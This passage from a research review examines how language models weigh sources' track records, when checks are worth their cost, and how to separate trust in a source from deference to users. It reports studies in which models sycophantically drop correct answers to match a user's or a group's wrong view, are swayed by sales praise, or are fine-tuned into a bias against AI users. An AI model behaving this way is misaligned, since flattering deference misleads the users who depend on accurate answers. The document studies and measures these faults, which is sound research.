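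Five of the six models counted a good record of predicting the river as evidence about natural causes, but barely as evidence about spiritual ones. Llama didn't even count it as evidence about other facts about the river, such as whether the ford was once deeper. That seems too strict, since someone who predicts a river well probably knows more about it than someone who guesses.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek seem to err in the other direction, by giving too much credit. They gave the better forecaster as much extra credit on fevers and orchard blight as on the river, although the log is direct evidence only about the river. In a smaller test with claims about the real world, DeepSeek rated religious claims, such as "God answers prayer", 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them. GPT-5's ratings moved by 10.7 points, and those of four other models by less than 5.

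The near-zero figures for spiritual causes partly reflect the low starting ratings discussed earlier. But when Guan cast the models as villagers who took the existence of spirits for granted, Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster 25 to 27 extra points on natural causes and only 5 to 9 on spiritual ones. This distinction is sensible because the log contains nothing about spirits. Guan compares this pattern to studies in which children expect a specialist's knowledge to be limited to their specialism.

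### When the forecaster credits a spirit

How far a track record should count beyond the cases it covers depends on what produced it. Guan therefore added one sentence in which the better forecaster explained his method. Depending on the version, he said that he read a marked post in the water every morning, that he had an intuitive sense of the river, or that a river spirit showed him what would happen. Nobody can check these self-descriptions, and the log was the same in every version.

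The table shows how much more the models believed him than the worse forecaster about natural causes.

| Model | Measuring post | Intuition | River spirit | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.9 | 17.2 | 7.9 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | −4.7 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 5.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 18.2 |
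| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.2 | −0.3 | −13.1 | 3.3 |

Every model trusted the forecaster less, by 5 to 18 points, when the river spirit replaced the measuring post in his description. Some of this drop is reasonable. A man who guessed would get 18 or more weeks right only about once in 5,000 tries, so the forecaster must have some skill. If he credits a spirit, he has probably misunderstood where that skill comes from, or he is hiding it. Either is a reason to trust him less about causes, and all these claims are about causes. Reading a post each morning at least suggests that he regularly looks for evidence.

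The size of the fall is harder to defend. With the spirit explanation, GPT-5 trusted the man with 18 correct weeks slightly less than the man with 10, who had said nothing about his method and might believe in the same spirit. That would make sense if forecasting the river well were almost no evidence of knowing about causes, but GPT-5 had given the same record 20 points when there was no explanation. One could even argue for trusting the forecaster more in this case, because he readily credits spirits but passed over that kind of explanation when he blamed the goat pens for a fever.

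The intuition condition suggests that models marked him down for different reasons. Haiku and Qwen penalised intuition at least as much as the spirit, so they may mark down any method that nobody can check. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised the spirit more. We could test for error more clearly by asking about new river forecasts after the same explanations. The log is direct evidence about those forecasts, so his own account of his skill should hardly matter.

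When the forecaster credited a spirit, trust in his spiritual explanations also fell in five models and rose by 1.1 points in Qwen. The gap between natural and spiritual trust narrowed in every model, but mainly because natural trust fell, so a tester who looked only at the gap would miss the fall in spiritual trust. Sonnet was the one real exception, and only when it played a villager in a world with spirits. In that role, the better forecaster's advantage on spiritual claims was 3.0 points if he read a post and 14.4 points if he credited the spirit.

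### Making the reliable source wrong

A model may give good answers without using the history if it can tell from the current answers which source is right. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They showed two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two peers' answers to five past questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, on the past questions and the new one. They trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

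At test time, the peer with the perfect history was now wrong and the other was right. If a model relied only on history, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%. If it judged only the new answers, its accuracy would stay about the same. The drop in accuracy therefore roughly measures how often history decided the answer. In a second test, both peers were wrong.

| Model and subject | What peers showed | Normal | Reversed | Both wrong |
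|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | Answer only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, mathematics | Answer and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | Answer only | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama, mathematics | Answer and reasoning | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, coding | Answer only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen, coding | Answer and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
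| Llama, coding | Answer only | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, coding | Answer and reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Accuracy never fell by more than 10.8 points after the reversal, so the models made little use of the history. The differences between rows deserve little weight because the mathematics percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 questions, in which case the largest drop is four questions.

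Steady accuracy would be reasonable if the models were solving the questions themselves, because their own working would be better evidence than a peer's track record. The second test makes it unlikely that they were. With answers only, the models scored at most 13.5% when both peers were wrong, although the same models had scored 38% to 65% after training without peers. They seem to have picked whichever peer's answer looked better.

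Zhou and colleagues call this blind conformity. However, one peer was right on every question in training, so choosing between the two answers was a good policy there. The test shows how that policy performs when its assumption fails.

The history was also harder to use than Guan's log because it showed the peers' past answers without marking which were correct. The models had to check those answers themselves, which is hard for a model with 3 billion parameters. Much stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, identified the reliable one of four peers more than 85% of the time. When the researchers made models assess the history before seeing the new question, reversing the peers lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by more than 40 points. A model that relies on a good record should do badly when that record suddenly becomes misleading, so a large drop suggests that the model used the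 history.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to rely on a source, check it or replace it depends on more than its reliability. In Chu and Huang's 324 scenarios, the rules give a partner's chance of success and the cost of each action. The researchers could so calculate the expected cost of every choice, including the costs of later decisions, by multiplying each possible cost by its probability and adding the results.

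In one scenario, an agent assigns a partner three jobs, the first and last in area X and the second in area Y. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30%. Failure on the last job carries a penalty of 12, while using a backup that guarantees success carries a penalty of 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X. If that happens, the partner is equally likely to be good or poor at X.

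- **If the first job succeeds,** the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%, then falls to 72.5% because of the software change. The last job will succeed 73.5% of the time, so delegating it costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, which is cheaper than the backup.
- **If the first job fails,** the chance falls to 25%, then rises to 35%. The last job will succeed 51% of the time, so delegating it costs 5.88 and the backup is better.

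The rules give an exact answer to Guan's question about how far a record extends. They make ability at X and Y independent, so the result of the Y job is no evidence about a job in X. The record on X is still evidence after the software change, but weaker than before.

Unlike a record the agent already has, a check is something the agent must pay for, and it is worth something only if the result could change what the agent does. In the Nairobi case, the odds of rain were 2.67 to 1 after the two services disagreed. Suppose the agent can buy a forecast from a third service whose errors are independent of theirs. If that service is right 65% of the time, a forecast of dry weather would lower the odds to 1.44 to 1. The agent would still predict rain, so the forecast is worthless. A service that is right 80% of the time could change the agent's prediction, and would cut its chance of error from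 27% to 20%. If an error costs 10, that forecast is worth 0.73.

Chu and Huang give an example of a test that is worth less than it costs. An archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it. The test would reduce later costs by an average of 0.046, so buying it raises the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it.

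This was part of a group of 74 scenarios about testing a partner before possibly replacing one. The last two columns of the table cover that group.

| Model | All three decisions correct (324 scenarios) | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
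| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

The models bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which could not have lowered later costs. The first column makes the judgement of DeepSeek and Qwen look worse than it was, because a reply that the researchers' program could not read ended the scenario and counted as an error. Each model also ran each scenario only once.

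An agent can sometimes learn about a source for less by working with it. In one scenario, reserving the routes of two shipping advisers has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, while relying on one adviser costs 1.860. But using one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices and lowers the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios like this, Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost 14 times, Haiku 15 times and Sol never. Sonnet overlooked the information it could gain through the work, even though it bought an explicit audit in all seven related scenarios where one was worthwhile.

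Too much checking can also prevent a model from acting. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), teams of four agents played a game in which each agent knew one part of a password. An agent could pay a coin to check another agent's part. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong password, but if nobody submitted a password, it eliminated an agent at random.

After games with a teammate that was always right, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made 58% to 85% fewer checks than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. GPT-5.4-mini made 41% fewer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. Flash earned the fewest coins in every condition. In the conditions where the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's eliminations happened because nobody had submitted a password.

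Chen also found that two failures in a row caused more suspicion than two failures spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate's part of the password when the failures were consecutive and 24% when they were spread apart. Part of this difference is expected, because the averages for spread-out failures include three games played when the teammate had failed only once.

### Records that the model has to find or build

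Agents choosing a partner for real work may have to look up a potential partner's track record. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models pass parts of longer tasks to one another and counted how often the models chose the best peer for the skill involved. Random choice among the other ten models would pick the best peer 10% of the time.

| What the deciding model could see | Best peer chosen |
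|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on vendors' claims and public leaderboards | 7.5% |
| Measured success rates, already in the prompt | 20.8% |
| The same success rates, available only on request | 29.5% |

Measured records helped, while the profiles based partly on vendors' claims did worse than names alone. Still, 29.5% is low, because Gao and colleagues defined the best peer by the same success rates that the records contained. In Prakash's simulation, replacing self-reported quality scores with verified ones raised average quality from 0.55 to 0.95, but the simulation used a fixed rule that always relied on the scores. A language model can read a good record and still choose for other reasons, such as price.

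In *DecisionBench*, choosing better peers did not improve the finished work, perhaps because the models rarely delegated. When they saw only their peers' names, they delegated at most 0.41 times per task on average in each of the three sets of tasks. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) likewise reports that memories of past peers changed whom agents consulted but did not detectably improve their answers.

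Judging peers by their track record is even harder when a model can learn about them only by trying them. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose between two peers 50 times in a row in each of 30 runs. They typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Once a model stops choosing a peer, it gets no new evidence that could correct a mistaken judgment of that peer.

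### Why the results differ

Model strength explains much of the difference when the task is to work out who has been right. When the models could see the outcomes beside the predictions, the smaller 2024 models often followed the label, while the 2026 models in the same test and all six of Guan's models mostly followed the record. Without the outcomes, the two 3-billion-parameter models hardly used the history, but the strongest models could usually identify the reliable peer.

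A model that is told how reliable a source is doesn't have to work that out, but it must still decide what the record is evidence of and how to act on it. When Chu and Huang supplied exact probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three others wrong that it had previously got right. Newer models can also make poor decisions about checking, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it bought more needless tests than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

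If a model picks the source with the better description over the one with the better track record, a tester can repeat the trial with each source's accuracy stated as a percentage. If the model then picks the more accurate source, it had probably failed to work out the accuracies from the record. If it still picks the source with the better description, a clearer record won't be enough to correct it.

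## Separating trust in a source from deference to the user

Suppose the Nairobi agent has told its user to expect rain, and the user replies, "I think it will stay dry." If the agent now forecasts a dry day, it may have treated the user's opinion as evidence, as it would a forecast from Skyline, or it may have agreed because this person is its user. The reply looks the same in both cases, but a better estimate of the user's reliability would help only if the agent had overrated what the user knows. An agent that agrees with any user would ignore that estimate.

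### Crediting one claim to two speakers

To separate trust in a source from deference to the user, a tester gives a model the same claim with the same description of the speaker, crediting it once to the user and once to someone else. If the model changes its answer by the same amount whether the nurse is the user or a third party, it is responding to what it assumes about nurses. Any larger change when the nurse is the user needs another explanation, such as deference.

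"A nurse I spoke to says the answer is B" reaches the model through the user, so some discount for hearsay is reasonable. A cleaner prompt would introduce the speaker as "a nurse, who is the user" or "a nurse, who is not the user" and then quote identical words. The topic should also be one on which the user has no inside knowledge, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Whether it is raining outside right now would be a poor choice, because the user may well be the best witness to that.

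Shapira and colleagues ran a version of this test on two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took exam questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user said "I believe the answer is..." than when the sentence attributed it to a friend or another person, so they gave the user's own view some extra weight. But they followed professors, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. When the user reported that a tool had returned the answer, most models shifted toward it nearly as much as when the tool returned it directly.

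*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion, using 14 open-weight models and about 42,000 factual questions. The models averaged 57% accuracy when the prompt included no opinion. Adding "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 16 points when X was wrong, a larger drop than from any framing that attributed the opinion only to the user. But accuracy varied by at most two points depending on whether users called themselves experts in the area, experts in something else or non-experts.

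The framing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had a larger effect than the outside expert, cutting accuracy to 28%. Seo and colleagues treat this as the strongest trigger of sycophancy, but some models may have been answering the question as written, since the question was about what "we" think and the sentence before it gave the answer.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise reports that a user's claimed expertise had no effect on how often models agreed with the user's wrong opinions, but that "I believe" swayed models more than "They believe". The difference between the two phrasings is hard to explain as a judgement of reliability, because grammatical person is weak evidence of how much the speaker knows.

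### When the user and a document disagree

A model that defers to its user should side with the user when another source disagrees. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, using 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, all well behind today's strongest. The questions covered everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each prompt contained a statement from the user, a statement from a document, both or neither, and each statement could be right or wrong. When both appeared, the researchers tested them in both orders.

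They then estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, a correct statement from the user multiplied the odds by 7.9, and one from a document multiplied them by 10.5. The model's ability to answer correctly without help multiplied them by 70.

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference was usually mild, with the user's influence averaging about 90% of the document's. The models' own knowledge had more influence than either, at 44% of the total on average and 77% in the GPT-4o family.

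These estimates measure how much correct statements help, but wrong documents were also more persuasive than wrong users. In one comparison, models kept a correct answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% of the time when a document did.

A mild preference for documents is defensible, since people who ask a question often don't know the answer. But the preference nearly disappeared when the statements were more natural and specific to the question, so it may matter less in real conversations than in a test with bare assertions.

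Training a text-continuing model to be an assistant strengthened its preference for the document over the user. In the Llama family, the user's influence fell from 119% of the document's to 85%. This doesn't mean that the models became less deferential to users overall, because the ratio would also fall if their trust in documents grew faster than their deference to users.

Shapira and colleagues had a user and an outside source endorse different wrong answers. Newer models that changed their answer more often switched to the one endorsed by the more trustworthy source, in many cases by a large margin.

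### How much movement towards a user is justified

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a fair measure of sycophancy shouldn't count every shift towards it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) offers two measures based on the model's stated probabilities.

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal. It then learns that the buyer has raised the offer, which it thinks would happen in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a deal should now be

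(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of a deal is instead 50%. It rises to 55% if the prompt adds that someone called Emma believes there will be a deal, and to 65% if the prompt adds that the user believes it. The first measure uses Emma as a control. The rise from 50% to 55% is the effect anyone's opinion would have, so only the further rise to 65% counts as sycophancy.

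The second measure is the model's error, meaning its distance from 57%. Emma's opinion reduces this error from 7 points to 2, while the user's opinion increases it to 8. Some movement towards a user's opinion can therefore improve an answer if the model had given the evidence too little weight.

Atwell and colleagues applied the first measure to forecasts of how conversations would end and to judgements of what is moral or culturally acceptable. The table shows how far each average shift would move an estimate that starts at 50%.

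| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini would look about equally sycophantic without the control. The control shows that all of Llama's shift is specific to the user, while most of GPT-4o mini's would have happened for anyone. These models are small or old, so the table is better evidence for the method than for how today's models behave.

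A weakness of the second measure is that its correct value comes only from the buyer's offer, so it stays at 57% whether or not anyone gives an opinion. If Emma or the user is a good judge of negotiations, a rational listener should go beyond 57%, but the measure would count that as an error. To fix this, the researchers would need to ask the model how often such a person is right and include its answer in the calculation.

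They also report that users' opinions increased the error whenever a model had already gone too far and then moved further in the same direction, which follows from arithmetic. Across all cases, users' opinions raised the error in some models and lowered it in others.

### Whether the user will see the answer

A model that agrees with users to please them may agree less when they won't see its answer. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

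The user's wrong belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information in a separate task for points, so the models had not simply ignored the instructions.

This is evidence that the models weren't deliberately trying to win the user's approval, but training that rewarded agreement could still have left a habit that persists when there is no one to please. The models in both conditions were also told that approval didn't count, which may have weakened any motive to seek it.

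### A user the model takes to be educated

A model that defers more to some users than to others may be judging how likely they are to be right. The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* reports an experiment with Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model. The model correctly answered a school mathematics problem, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason.

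The experimenter changed the model's internal state along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to its estimate of the user's education. The prompt never mentioned education. An equally large change in a random direction had no effect.

After a commenter objected that a model should listen to people who know more, the experimenter ran the reverse test, in which the model's answer was wrong and the user's correction was right.

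| The model takes the user to be | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uneducated | 39% | 64% |
| No change made | 62% | 86% |
| Educated | 97% | 99.5% |

With its internal state unchanged, the model accepted valid corrections 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When that state was changed to represent the user as educated, the model accepted nearly every correction, and the gap fell to 2.5 points. When it was changed to represent the user as uneducated, the model rejected about a third of valid corrections.

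Accepting nearly every correction can still be a good policy if those users are usually right. If a share *p* of their corrections are valid, the model ends up with the right answer in about 0.995*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) of cases, compared with 0.86*p* + 0.38(1 − *p*) without the change. The change therefore improves accuracy when *p* is above 72%.

But this argument is weaker for arithmetic, which the model could have checked. The experimenter replied to the commenter that a user's identity might be a reason to check again, but that the result should then decide the answer. The model's concessions were shortest when it conceded most often, which suggests it did not recalculate.

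The experiment tested one old model on one task, and the experimenter scripted the wrong answers in the reverse test instead of using the model's own mistakes. The corrections also came from the user, with no third party involved. The effect of education looks like a judgement of reliability, since a model that simply deferred to users would agree with uneducated ones too, but the model might defer more to educated users. Repeating the test with an educated or uneducated friend as the source of the correction would help distinguish these explanations.

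Writing "I am an expert" in a prompt may change a model's internal estimate of the user less than editing that estimate directly does. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that claimed expertise hardly matters.

### Agreement among peers

A model can also defer to a group that doesn't include its user. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. They then showed each model answers from six invented peers, such as "Mary: I go with (B)", and asked again. These peers had only names and, in some conditions, job titles, unlike the peers with known histories described earlier.

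| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all peers wrong) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all peers right) |

Wrong peers raised the first rate by 47.3 points, while right peers raised the second by 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the gap.

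The makeup of the mixed group explains more of it. Three members gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer led every alternative by at least two votes. Six right peers increase that lead to six votes, a change of four, while six wrong peers turn it into a deficit of six, a change of eight and so twice as large.

If we compare the unanimous groups directly, the gap shrinks to 62.9% against 51.5%. The gap reverses for Qwen2.5-7B, which six wrong peers misled on 95.5% of questions and six right peers corrected on 98.2%.

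This conformity isn't necessarily a mistake. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between using other people's answers as evidence and going along with them because of social pressure. Agreement among six independent peers is strong evidence even if each is only moderately reliable. To check which a model is doing, a tester could tell it that five of the peers had copied the sixth. If the model is using the answers as evidence, it should then give the group little more weight than a single peer.

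Models rated their own confidence slightly lower after switching to a unanimous group's answer than after switching when the group was mixed. They might have gone along without being convinced, but these self-ratings may not be accurate.

### Distrust learned from descriptions of users

The studies so far changed the prompt, but in *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's training data about people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on collections of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The collections covered the same tasks but gave users different motives. In one, people mostly used AI to help others (prosocial), and in another, they mostly used it to exploit others (antisocial).

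The researchers then had the models play a trust game. The model receives $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. The prosocial models sent more to strangers than the antisocial ones, although the training texts described AI users, not people in general.

The antisocial models trusted AI users less than ordinary people even when both had equally good records. After seeing ten generous exchanges, these models sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to someone described as a regular user of an AI assistant. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to each. The antisocial models' lower trust in AI users is therefore a bias against a type of source.

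After ten exchanges in which the other side returned little, the antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Their distrust was specific to people. The prosocial models still sent $4.30 to the exploitative person, so expecting the best of people does not guarantee good judgement either.

The researchers repeated the experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B. The prosocial version again sent more to a stranger than the antisocial version did ($3.40 against $1.10), and the antisocial version again sent more to the device than to the person ($3.50 against $1.50). But the prosocial version sent more to the device than the antisocial version did ($6.50 against $3.50), whereas in Qwen it had sent less.

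The antisocial Qwen models distrusted users but did not flatter them more. They saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models, and more often assumed that people wanted validation. But they scored lowest on excessive validation, evasiveness and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. These scores came from replies to requests for advice, so they don't show whether the models would also be less likely to accept a user's factual claims.

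### Whether the two share a mechanism

Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B agreeing with users who were wrong. Setting these weights to zero reduced this agreement and left most other abilities intact, but it also made the models less likely to accept answers from experts, references and tools, including correct ones. When the researchers searched again using only outside sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples.

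Kumar and Chopra used another method and found more separation between trust in a source and deference to the user. They attributed the same wrong answer to either "the verified source" or a user who claimed to be a domain expert, and removed the internal direction associated with each. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 70 points and with the user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42.

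The two results are compatible if one part of the mechanism responds to any endorsed answer and another responds to who endorsed it. Kumar and Chopra suggest this explanation but did not isolate the part that responds to any endorsed answer. A model that has learned not to defer to its users may still accept misleading claims from a web page, so a tester has to check its responses to both users and web pages.

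### What to call sycophancy

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues apply "factual sycophancy" to any shift towards a user's unsupported false belief, even if the model would shift as far towards a stranger's. Atwell and colleagues count only how much further the model shifts for the user than for someone else. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgement shifts, from social sycophancy, such as excessive praise, which can leave the judgement unchanged.

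The narrower use is more helpful for choosing a remedy. As *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues, two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different fixes. The following names distinguish those reasons.

| What the test finds | Best name |
|---|---|
| A claim moves the model too far, and further from the user than from a third party with the same description and knowledge | Sycophancy |
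| The model agrees with a group more than the members' reliability and independence justify | Conformity |
| A label changes the model's trust although it says nothing about accuracy | Source bias |
| A claim moves the model too far, whoever makes it | Poor weighing of evidence |
| The movement matches how reliable the speaker is | Reasonable updating |

One answer can fit more than one row. When Llama-2 gave in to a supposedly educated user, it weighed the evidence poorly, because it could have checked the sum. This may also have been sycophancy, but that experiment couldn't test for it. A title is usually some evidence of accuracy, so most effects of expert titles fall in the last two rows, depending on the size of the effect.

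A model that rarely agrees with users doesn't necessarily have good judgement. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these it was then given the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus was rejecting most answers whoever supplied them, including some that would have corrected its mistakes.

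## Making the choice depend on reliability

A useful remedy makes a model follow reliable sources more and unreliable ones less, rather than just making it more distrustful overall. Designers can change what the model reads, its instructions, the order in which it reasons, or its training.

### Changing what the model reads

The easiest place to start is the listing. Wang compared listings in ordinary prose with listings in structured fields, which give each capability and limit its own entry. In each of four test applications, one tool's numeric limit was too small for the job. The email tool, for example, could reach only three recipients. When a prose listing included sales praise for the inadequate tool, GPT-5.4-nano chose the adequate tool 49% of the time, compared with 88% when the listings used fields and had no sales text.

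| Format of the listings | No praise | Praise on the inadequate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Most of this gain came from removing praise, since nano already chose correctly 84% of the time when the prose contained none. The format still helps because a field for the maximum number of recipients leaves no room for praise, which a registry can't easily strip out of a provider's sentences. The format made no clear difference for GPT-5.4-mini. In two applications, the model scored 79% with praise in prose and 75% with praise beside fields, but 100% in either format without praise.

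Even with fields alone, nano chose the wrong tool in 30% of the file-handling trials, which required comparing megabytes with gigabytes. A registry could state limits in the units that requests use, or a program could compare the numbers and remove inadequate tools before the model sees the list. But a provider can enter a false limit as easily as it can write "world-class", and Wang did not test any way of verifying the entries.

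Other changes keep the sales text and add something to offset it. The table shows how much each change shifted the share of trials in which models chose the sales-heavy tool, in percentage points. The data come from the exploratory study, in three consumer applications.

| Model | "Sponsored" label | Star rating | Warning in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3 | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | −34 | −42 | 0 |
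| GPT-5.4-mini | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The "Sponsored" label had a large effect on four of the five models, but most still chose the sales-heavy tool more often than the other one. The label marks paid listings without indicating which tool is better, so models may also choose a sponsored tool less often when it suits the job best. And it doesn't address praise in listings that nobody paid to promote.

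Randomising the order of the list is fair to providers because no tool permanently holds the favoured slot. It doesn't help the user much, since a model that picks by position will now pick a random tool. To improve the choice, an agent can run both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, which takes twice the compute. Structured fields also help, cutting the gap between nano's two slots from 71 points to 20 in the applications with numeric limits.

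Wang recommends that registries combine verified fields, hidden sales text and random order, but has not tested the combination. Hiding the sales text would also leave providers with nothing to gain from praise, because agents would never see it. When agents can see it, Wang calculates that in a two-tool registry used by nano, adding praise benefits a provider unless it costs more than 92% of the provider's fair share of the traffic.

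### Telling the model what to do

The last column of the table shows that only Claude responded to a warning. Telling models not to favour any news outlet also failed in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Song and colleagues tried a more specific instruction on five models choosing between products from a favoured and an avoided shop, with no price shown. Telling the models that the source had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price" changed the share of picks that went to the favoured shop by at most 1.3 percentage points.

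Instructions work better when they give the model something to use instead. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. When they told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When they told it to prioritise delivery time, its choice of the fastest seller rose from 53.9% to 69.3%, but price then had less effect on its choices, so a user who cares about both has to mention both.

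Song and colleagues got a similar result by telling the models that the *avoided* shop usually had low prices. The favoured shop's pick share fell by 7 to 23 points. It dropped to about 52%, close to an even split, in GPT-5.4-nano, but stayed between 74% and 83% in the other four models. This is a poor remedy because the designer has to know which shop the model avoids, and the instruction replaces one unsupported assumption about prices with another. Giving the model the actual price is better if it is available.

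An instruction can also make the model assess the source before it reacts to the claim. The rating prompt from Ashkinaze and colleagues had the model score the source's reliability from 0 to 1, explain how the score affected its answer, and only then give a final number. This roughly tripled source discernment, from about 0.03 to 0.089, which is still close to zero.

Other prompts in the same study helped with different faults:

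- **Treating the answer as a Bayesian update.** Models were to combine their first answer with the new evidence, weighted by the source's reliability. Source discernment improved, but the models moved too far overall and gave up correct answers more often.
- **Checking the first answer.** Models had to say whether their original answer was correct before changing it. They then kept correct answers more often.
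- **Reasoning step by step.** This improved two measures of whether models moved towards the truth, but the prompt didn't mention reliability.

In 21.3% of trials across the experiment, a model with a wrong answer moved towards the truth, and in 22.1% it moved away. In another 8.2%, it abandoned a correct answer. If a prompt such as the Bayesian one makes a model move further in all these cases, it does about as much harm as good. A designer who adds such a prompt should therefore measure how often the model abandons correct answers, as well as how well it distinguishes between sources.

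### Judging the sources before seeing their answers

In the prompts above, the model reads the claim and judges the source at the same time, so a persuasive claim can influence the judgement. *Epistemic Context Learning*, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed for agents with a history of past answers, separates the two steps:

1. The model sees only the peers' answers to past questions. It writes an assessment of each peer, or names the most trustworthy one.
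2. A new prompt replaces the history with that assessment and adds the new question and the peers' answers to it. The model then gives its own answer.

The model hasn't seen the current answers yet, so they can't affect the assessment. Even without training, splitting one prompt into two raised the accuracy of two 3-billion-parameter models by 7 to 26 points in the six comparisons with complete results.

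Zhou and colleagues then trained the models with a separate reward for each step. In the first step, the model earned 1 for naming the reliable peer and 0 for naming any other. In the second, it earned a reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B in the two-peer test described earlier.

| Subject and what peers showed | One prompt | One prompt, naming reward | Two steps | Two steps, naming reward |
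|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics, answer and reasoning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Coding, answer only | 75.7% | 55.4% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Coding, answer and reasoning | 86.5% | 82.4% | 91.9% | 100% |

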